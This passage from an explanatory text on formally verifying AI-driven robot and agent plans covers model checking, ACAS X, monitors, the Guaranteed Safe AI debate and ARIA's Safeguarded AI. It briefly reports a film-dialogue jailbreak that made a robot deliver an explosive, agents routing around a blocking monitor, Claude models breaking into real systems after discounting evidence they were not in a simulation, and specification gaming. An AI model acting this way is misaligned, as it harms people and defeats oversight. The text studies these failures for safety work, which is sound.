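Init describes the initial states, Trans describes the permitted steps, and Prop describes the constraint. A general-purpose logic solver looks for values that make the formula true, and any such values describe a run that breaks the constraint. The hospital plan takes at most four steps, so checking runs of up to four steps covers every possible run. For a robot that works all day, finding no counterexample within 50 steps does not rule out a violation at step 51.

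### Certificates that a small program can check

Model checkers are large programs, and a bug could make one miss a dangerous state. To guard against this, engineers can require the model checker to output a certificate. For the hospital plan, the list of nine states is enough. A much simpler program then confirms that

- both initial states are on the list;
- every step from a state on the list leads to a state on the list;
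- no state on the list has Unplug next while Oxygen is true.

By induction, no run leaves the list, so no run breaks the constraint. The small program's check doesn't depend on how the model checker found the list, so a bug in the model checker may produce a certificate that fails, but it cannot make a dangerous plan pass.

Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, use certificates to show that a planning problem has no solution when actions take time and can overlap. If engineers make harm the goal, "no solution" means that no sequence of the modelled actions and events leads to harm. Such certificates are harder to produce than evidence that a plan works. A plan needs no separate certificate, since a program can check it by running through its steps, but a certificate of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the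 worst case.

Wang and Abdulaziz's system translates the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and passes it to a fast, unverified model checker. The translation is complicated enough that it could contain mistakes, so they proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover. The program that checks the certificates is also proved correct in Isabelle. An assessor still has to trust Isabelle's proof checker, the compiler, the hardware and the grounder, a program that turns a template such as "unplug trolley x" into a separate action for each trolley.

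Theorem provers can also handle models with infinitely many states, such as those with continuous positions and speeds. A person or a program supplies the proof, and a small core program checks every step. Language models can now write some of these proofs. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) has them write generalized plans, each of which solves a whole family of problems, along with proofs of completeness that the theorem prover Lean checks. In *LeanPlan* (2026), language models write search heuristics for thirteen planning domains and prove that the heuristics never overestimate the remaining cost, which lets a planner find the lowest-cost plan. The language models don't have to be trusted, because Lean rejects faulty proofs. However, neither of these properties concerns harm. Lean also accepts a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so someone still has to read the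 theorem to check that it states the intended property.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X

ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners, tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It looks up its advice in a huge table of scores computed by an optimisation program. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) could not verify the table directly, so they split the work into a proof and a comparison.

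For each piece of advice they defined a safe region, a set of relative positions and speeds. They proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera that if the aircraft start in the region and the pilot follows the advice, the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They wrote the region as two formulas, one that refers to all future moments and is easier to use in a proof, and one that contains only arithmetic on the current state, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. They proved the two formulas equivalent, which let them check the table without simulating any flights. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses both formulas as an example of carrying a safety proof over to a rewritten model.

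The comparison covered 648,591,384,375 points in the table. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, it found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3%, where the table's advice was outside its safe region although other advice would have been inside. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no advice meets the safety condition, so not all of it was proved safe.

In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing and would have passed the other aircraft safely. The table's advice is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft nearly collide. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, and the developers began to improve them. The developers had independently found this kind of behaviour in simulations.

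Many other counterexamples were less serious. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, but the first proof required each piece of advice to be safe if the pilot followed it forever. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proved a second condition that allows for later corrections. Under the first condition, about 15 billion of the roughly 196 billion points where no advice was yet in force were counterexamples, or nearly 8%. Under the second, the whole table had between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the pilot's assumed reaction time and acceleration. The comparison took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each.

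Jeannin and colleagues call this comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. They checked only points in the ACAS X table, but in flight the system interpolates between them. They also assumed perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer dropped the straight-line assumption. They treated the encounter as a game and proved that the pilot has a winning strategy whatever the other aircraft does within given limits. These include a limit on its vertical acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee an escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

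### Checking plans written by language models

When a language model writes the plan, a language model usually also translates the plan and the rules into the form a model checker requires. In *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 writes a plan and translates the user's rules into LTL. The system turns each formula back into English for the user to confirm, then runs a model checker. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 tries again, up to three attempts in all. In one test scenario, a counsellor must escort three family members through a hospital one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together.

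The user confirms an English paraphrase of each rule, but the formula may not mean the same thing. In one of the system's example rules, after somebody cooks dinner, the evening will include homework, walking the dog and cleaning up. The formula requires all four events but sets no order, so a plan that puts the cleaning before the cooking could pass. If the hospital robot's rule "after the nurse has moved the patient, unplug the trolley" went through the same template, the robot could unplug the trolley before the nurse has moved the patient.

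Users can also lower the strictness of a rule, which makes the system less likely to include it in a check. One of the 12 people in the user study set the rule against travelling without an escort to 70%, although the scenario presents it as a hospital safety protocol. Participants rated the full system as more useful than GPT-4 alone, but the study did not measure how often its plans were safe.

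Ramani and colleagues tested translation by having GPT-5 write a formal model and an LTL goal for each of a set of plans in English. The model checker's verdict was right for 95.89% of the plans, excluding the 6.87% for which it gave no verdict. GPT-5 was right 99.59% of the time when it judged the plans itself. Some of its formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. Translation followed by model checking was therefore less accurate overall, but it leaves a model that an engineer can inspect for mistakes. Newer language models may well translate better, but a model checker cannot detect translation errors.

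*As You Wish* (2026), a paper on farming robots, has a separate language model write the rules without seeing the plan, so that the rules and the plan are less likely to share a misunderstanding. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) checks software agents' plans before the agents use any tools, when there are no actions to undo. Its formal model also tracks where each piece of data came from, and the agent receives any counterexample so that it can repair the plan.

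*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of this kind and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. The reviewers rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low because each rests on only one or two studies.

### Monitoring while the robot works

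A runtime monitor is a program that compares what happens with what the proof requires. It can test the harm constraint itself, as an execution check does when it blocks an action. Jeannin and colleagues proposed such a monitor for ACAS X, as a last step that would compare each piece of advice with the safe regions and replace it if necessary.

Blocking individual unsafe actions doesn't make a whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes.

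A monitor can also check whether the assumptions hold. For the original ACAS X proof, it would raise an alarm if the other aircraft turned, or if the pilot had not reacted within the assumed delay. It can detect only failures visible in a finite record, so an assumption such as "the nurse will come" needs a deadline, just as the task of clearing the corridor did.

The robot also needs something safe to do when an alarm sounds. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough in the past, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. It calls for checks at several stages in AI-controlled robots. In one case it cites, instructions phrased as film dialogue led a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device, a delivery that a limit on speed or force would not have stopped.

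### What trials without a failure can show

Tests run the real software, often on the real machine, so they can expose mistakes that a proof about a model would miss. They cover only a sample of situations, though. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3/n

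| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 58 | About 5% |
| 21,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in a million would take 4.7 million trials. Showing the rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour that Sifakis cites for safety-critical systems would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one robot running continuously. Tests alone cannot establish rates this low, which is a good reason to have a proof as well.

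The first two rows show the lunar-rover trials by Huang and colleagues. The 58 runs in the full simulator covered only 16 missions, each at least three times, so they are not 58 independent samples of what could happen on the Moon. The 21,000 simpler trials used the same execution software in a sampled world that follows the designers' equipment rules. The safety theorem's assumptions hold by construction in that world, so a hazardous action would have exposed a bug in the software or an error in the proof. These simpler trials are strong evidence that the software implements the algorithm, but provide almost no evidence that the assumptions would hold on the Moon.

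Trials in a designer's own simulator cannot reveal a missing concept either, no matter how many are run. If nobody thought of infusion pumps, the simulator contains none, so no trial can end with a patient losing one.

Random trials can also miss dangers that the simulator does contain. If 3 in every 100 trolleys have a patient on the device, there is a 17% chance that 58 randomly chosen trolleys include no patients. To show that the robot injures fewer than 1% of the patients it meets, engineers need about 300 trials with a patient or a dummy. Finding that many patients at random would take about 10,000 trolleys, so it is better to set up the dangerous cases deliberately. Counterexamples from a proof are a good source of such cases, and the ACAS X developers turned many of theirs into stress tests.

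### A procedure for an assessor

Barrett and colleagues, who wrote the RobotCorp safety case, give a method for assessing whether the person who approves a system understands it well enough. They warn that documents written by AI can look coherent without any person understanding them. In their method, every claim needs an argument and evidence, and every simplification needs a reason why it is "true enough" for the decision. The approver also records what they do not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them.

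For a planning agent, an assessor could proceed as follows:

1. Read the harm constraint and the theorem, restate both in plain words, and run the certificate checker again on the exact plan and model that the robot will use.
2. List the assumptions. To find unstated ones, add events that the model excludes, one at a time, and see whether the check fails.
3. Name the evidence for each assumption, including the number of independent trials and the upper limit they give.
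4. State what observation at run time would show that the assumption has failed, and what the robot would then do.
5. Record whatever nobody could test or explain, and decide whether the robot may work despite it.

For the invented hospital plan, the result might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence before use | Observation that shows a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Look never reports "idle" when a patient is on the device | 3,000 independent trials with a dummy patient and no misses, for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | The device's flow meter shows oxygen flowing after Look has reported "idle" |
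| A nurse who gets a call moves the patient within 300 seconds | The ward's call records | Oxygen is still flowing 300 seconds after the call |
| Nobody connects a patient between Look and Unplug | Tests of a lock on the device's oxygen outlet | The lock opens, or oxygen starts to flow, after Look |
| The trolley powers only the oxygen device | An inspection of the trolley's wiring | The trolley draws more power than the oxygen device can use |

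The robot can make all these observations before it pulls the plug, so it still has time to leave the trolley alone. An alarm that sounds when a patient's oxygen stops would also reveal a false assumption, but only after the harm has begun. If the robot has no way to detect that an assumption is false before harm begins, the assessor should ask for stronger evidence or another sensor before approving the robot.

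## Judging whether the model matches the world

The assessor could test each assumption about the hospital trolley because the plan was short and the list had only four entries. A robot that works all over a hospital, or a self-driving car in a city, depends on far more assumptions, and nobody can list them all. Researchers disagree about whether a formal model of such a place can ever be good enough to support a guarantee.

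In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that it is possible to judge whether a model matches the world. They want AI systems in critical roles to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they think tests alone cannot show that a system meets them. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. The failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade only once engineers had a deeper theory of how bridges work.

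The framework has three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs instead. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include more possible effects than can actually occur. Most of the dispute is about this requirement.

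### Grading the three components

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are independent, so level 3 on one does not correspond to level 3 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A black-box simulator learned from data | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
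| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against scientists' own models | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
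| 5 | None needed; the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
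| 9 | | | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The hospital plan reaches level 10, since anyone can read its nine-state certificate. But its specification is only at level 3 and its world model is at level 3 at best, and the engineers still overlooked the infusion pump. A level 4 world model would not necessarily help, because the laws of physics don't determine what somebody has plugged into a trolley. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics leaves out facts about the starting state, such as which molecules are toxic to human cells.

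### Uncertainty without known probabilities

Some uncertain events can be assigned a probability, such as a pump failure that happens in 1% of runs. When nobody can justify a probability, economists call the uncertainty Knightian. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include both kinds, and they suggest treating people's behaviour as Knightian. The model lists the things a visitor might do, rather than predicting which one they will do, and the verifier has to prove the plan safe for all of them.

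Mitsch and colleagues assume a limit of this kind, a maximum speed for people. The robot doesn't need a theory of why people walk where they do, and engineers can easily inspect the assumption.

The framework also allows for errors in the model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least

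(1 − ε)ⁿ

However, someone has to supply ε, because it can't be derived from the model. A small ε suits sensors that occasionally fail, but not a model that leaves out infusion pumps, because that model is wrong from the first step on every ward that has one.

### Auditing the ontology instead of the plans

Dalrymple has argued elsewhere that people should check the ontology and the specification rather than each plan. A very capable AI may produce plans that are too complex for anyone to follow, or that look good to a reviewer but turn out to be harmful. Scientific principles and safety requirements are usually much simpler than engineering blueprints, so people would audit the concepts and the requirements, and a verified program would check a certificate for each plan. People would still look at simulated results, but only to notice requirements they had forgotten.

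This saves a lot of work because the two-line definition of a critical trolley covers every plan for every trolley in the hospital. But a mistake in that definition also affects every plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme based on this approach, Ammann accepts that as verification scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

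A mistake in a definition is sometimes easier to find by reading a plan than by reading the definition itself. A nurse who reads "unplug the trolley in room 4" may remember the infusion pump in that room, while an auditor who reads the general definition sees nothing wrong with it. Reading a sample of plans is therefore a good way to test the model, although reading every plan is a poor way to approve thousands of them.

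### Whether any model can cover people

A sound model has to include everything that could happen, but to be useful it must also exclude enough for at least one plan to count as safe. Critics doubt that a model involving people can do both. A visitor on the ward might lean on a switch, pull out a tube or plug a heater into the trolley. If the model allows all of these actions, no plan counts as safe, but if it omits any possible action, the guarantee fails when someone takes that action.

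The problem is worse when a robot encounters something new. The robot can recognise that something is unfamiliar only if its internal representation separates it from familiar things, and critics argue that nobody can prove the representation will do this for things nobody has yet seen. For instance, manufacturers keep introducing new kinds of scooter, whose riders move in new ways.

Supporters reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if it does stay below 50, which may be enough for the proof. Engineers can also leave out detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Adding three springs to the model reproduced this contact well enough for the robot to win against people.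 This shows that a simple model can be useful, but nobody had proved a limit on the springs' error, and losing a point at table tennis does little harm.

Supporters would also prepare for the model to be wrong. In one design, an advanced controller that nobody fully trusts runs the robot, and a simpler backup can take over. The verifier checks only that the backup could still recover after the next couple of steps, so it doesn't have to prove the advanced controller's whole plan safe. The same rule kept the trolley within reach of a socket. The backup's own model must be right, but it is much smaller and so easier to check.

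The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true, and the monitor checks those assumptions. Designers can therefore believe in the guarantee and still have reason to include monitors and backups, though one critic objected that this belief would make them pointless. A better reason for doubt is that the monitor's sensors cannot detect some false assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

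The second argument is weaker than it seems, because a model inside a capable AI may predict well and still be useless to an auditor. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the model covers people. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives an example from driving. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case needs to establish the causal effect of reduced visibility on a particular car, and the point at which the evidence for that car's safety no longer applies. Zou finds that current world models usually don't include such limits and assumptions.

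The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Supporters concede that the approach suits well-understood systems, such as power grids and supply chains, and works less well where the outcome depends on what individual people do. The hospital corridor falls between these cases. A maximum speed is enough for proofs about collisions, but nobody has an equally simple limit for what visitors may connect, press or unplug.

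### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even with a perfect model, engineers have to define harm. People disagree about borderline cases, and any measurable substitute may fail once a planner optimises against it. A robot that must keep a patient's oxygen reading above a threshold could satisfy the rule by moving the sensor to a healthy person. Manipulation is even harder to define, and one critic asked how anybody would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. To tell whether an argument misleads people, a verifier would seem to need a theory of good reasoning or of what people truly value.

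Supporters answer that they don't need a complete definition. For each application, engineers can mark out the states the system must never enter, and include some harmless ones to be safe. This is often easier for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can write down what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the car does not touch a pedestrian" is fairly clear. AI tools can also look for cases where two candidate specifications conflict, so that people can decide which one they meant.

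To prevent manipulation, supporters propose limiting what the AI can communicate. If it has to prove that its solution is correct and unique, it can only give that solution or decline to answer, so it can send at most one bit of hidden information. Dalrymple would also keep detailed knowledge of how people respond to language out of the world model, so that a planner could not search for persuasive plans. A critic replied that any useful action changes people's lives in countless small ways, and that it is still unclear how a formal rule would permit those changes but forbid propaganda.

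Supporters present their approach as a way to build many narrow, safe systems. They do not claim to have a specification for chatbots, because conversation is too open-ended. Critics want to know how much economically valuable work the narrow systems could do, and so far nobody has given them a figure.

One of Ammann's example specifications sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. With that baseline, as with a default action of standing still, doing nothing can never count as harm.

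### A car that does not cause collisions

A 2024 proposal for provably safe self-driving cars puts these arguments to the test on a machine that already exists. It combines four parts:

- a small, formally verified operating system
- sensors with known failure rates
- a set of mathematical driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)
- a simple verified program that blocks any command from the car's neural network that would break the rules

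RSS requires a car to stay at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian even if it accelerates for its whole response time before braking. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, responds within 0.5 seconds, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s². While responding, it covers 5.25 metres and reaches 11 metres per second. It then needs 12.1 metres to stop. With the 50-centimetre margin, it must begin to respond at least 17.85 metres from somebody standing in the road.

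If ice reduces the braking to 1 m/s², the same car hits the person at about 9.8 m/s, almost its original speed. Its sensors work and the proof contains no error, but the assumption about the brakes is false.

The proposal first claimed that cars following the RSS rules would *have* accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A critic pointed out that roads can be slippery, that software can misread a road's layout, and that pedestrians don't follow RSS. The revised proposal changed "have" to "cause", excluded pedestrians who jump out too late for the car to avoid them, and added "modulo assumptions" to the title.

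| Event | Does the narrower claim cover it? |
|---|---|
| The car drives too close to the vehicle in front and hits it | Yes |
| Somebody steps into the road at a safe distance | Yes, the car must brake even if it has right of way |
| Somebody jumps out two metres ahead | No, because no car could stop in time |
| The road is icier than the model allows | No, because an assumption is false |
| The software doesn't recognise a person | No, except as a failure rate that engineers have to estimate separately |
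| Somebody uses the car as a weapon | No |

The narrower claim is still useful because it would rule out a large class of crashes, and no design can guarantee that nobody will ever run into the car. However, it only concerns responsibility, and a person can be injured without the car being responsible. People may also disagree about who is responsible, and manufacturers have a financial interest in a definition that blames somebody else. If a car skids on ice, the cause could be the weather, the city's failure to salt the road, or the car's speed. The answer depends on the baseline, as it did for Richens and colleagues and for Beckers and colleagues.

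RSS alone would not have prevented the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. The rules would have required the car to brake, but its software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. The RSS safety claim also doesn't cover what a car does after a collision, which is when the Cruise taxi caused much of the harm.

Critics also expect the program that blocks commands either to restrict the car so much that it drives badly or to let through actions that nobody has proved safe. The author replied that for most of the rules the program only has to limit the car's speed, which is easy to check. The discussion did not settle this, and a working car would be better evidence than either argument.

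Past test drives can't fully establish that an autonomous car's model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million safe miles are weak evidence of future safety if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Critics add that safety has to be maintained after the cars are on the road. Budget cuts and staff turnover in the team that investigates near misses can make a car more dangerous even though its safety proof hasn't changed.

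### Whether the work will be ready in time

Formal proofs have traditionally taken experts a lot of time, and the effort grows quickly with the size of the system. Critics complain that supporters cite the dangers of powerful general AI to argue that the work is important, but cite narrow, well-understood systems to argue that it is feasible. One critic called the whole framework vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Dalrymple once gave an early version of the plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

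Supporters expected AI to do most of the work of writing models and proofs. The best available test of this prediction is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple launched and that has been running since mid-2024. The original plan was to build "gatekeepers", which check an AI's outputs against a world model and a specification, for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials. Success was then meant to help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

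The winner of the programme's competition for machine-learning research would have received £18 million to develop the AI that the gatekeepers needed, according to an archived call in ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025) explains that the programme stopped the competition because frontier models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools for modelling and verification.

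The programme then changed direction again. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that it dropped the planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus. The original plan relied on the hypothesis that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example by verifying the software that protects power and water systems. It is due to end in late 2027.

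ARIA-funded work so far is mostly groundwork, and none of it has produced a verified controller for a machine that works among people. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses for AI. Other researchers have published theory, including the work on contracts and Lyapunov functions. A newer version of ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects as closed and others as active, and includes a call for further proposals in cybersecurity.

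Supporters were right that AI would take over much of the technical work, which happened faster than they had planned for, and critics were right that physical systems would be slow to follow. Software is a sensible place to start, because a program's behaviour is far easier to describe than a hospital ward's. An earlier American military programme had shown that verified components could withstand sustained attacks, even on a crewed helicopter. But a model of software can still be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs had not modelled.

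Ammann still plans to move on to physical systems as the tools mature. For subjects such as ecology and economics, where causes are uncertain, she suggests that the verifier may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct. Such a check would be useful to scientists, but a consistent model can still be wrong about who would be harmed.

### A simulation that was real

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models have increased pressure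 on governments to regulate AI.

Nobody had offered a formal proof for these tests, but the same mistake would undermine one. If the model treats the network as isolated, a verifier can correctly prove that no action affects an outside system, but the proof doesn't apply to a network that has an outside connection. The false assumption was also unusually dangerous because it applied to every action at once. Nothing in a simulation has lasting consequences, so an agent that believes it is in one will treat all its actions as reversible.

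The lunar rover's execution check suggests a better rule, because it never counts a statement from the planner or the inventory as knowledge. The agent should treat "this is a simulation" the same way and assume that every system it can reach is real until a measurement outside its control confirms that the network is isolated. The testers can also put a monitor on the connection that ends the test as soon as any traffic leaves. Evidence against the assumption of a simulation existed during these tests, so a separate component looking for it could have stopped them.

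### Measuring before acting

A robot can also check its model against the world by running a physical test before it acts. *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) presents a Princeton University design for doing this in robots whose users may be trying to misuse them.

The design borrows from nuclear inspections, in which the host country and the inspectors each supply part of the measuring equipment. On one side of the box, a language model turns the user's request into commands for the robot's motors. The commands travel only one way, to the other side, which checks them against safety rules. Because the checker never receives the request, the user can't argue for an exception, but the checker also lacks useful context, such as why the user wants an object moved.

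In the demonstration, Boston Dynamics' robot Spot is asked to put a metal cube in a shipping container. The cube could be aluminium or uranium, and the robot has a Geiger counter and a scale to find out. The checker combines three methods:

1. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set is too large, the robot asks for help.
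2. It uses a knowledge base to discard unreasonable interpretations.
3. It runs a physical test if the probability that the result would change its decision, multiplied by what is at stake, exceeds the cost of the test.

If the checker is certain enough that the plan is safe, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the box silently discards the commands. On a ward, the robot would also need a backup action, because stopping is not always safe.

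Glaser and colleagues describe a concept and a prototype but report no success rates. The 90% figure depends on new situations resembling those used to calibrate the method, and a hostile user will try to create situations that don't.

The third step can protect the robot from a false entry in its model, but not from a missing concept. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a Geiger reading would change the decision, a wrong decision would do 1,000 units of damage, and running the test is as bad as 5 units of damage. The expected benefit of the test is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units, so the robot runs it, and the false entry does no harm. But if the model has no concept of radioactivity, it gives a zero probability that a reading would change the decision, so the robot has no reason to use a Geiger counter, even if it is carrying one.
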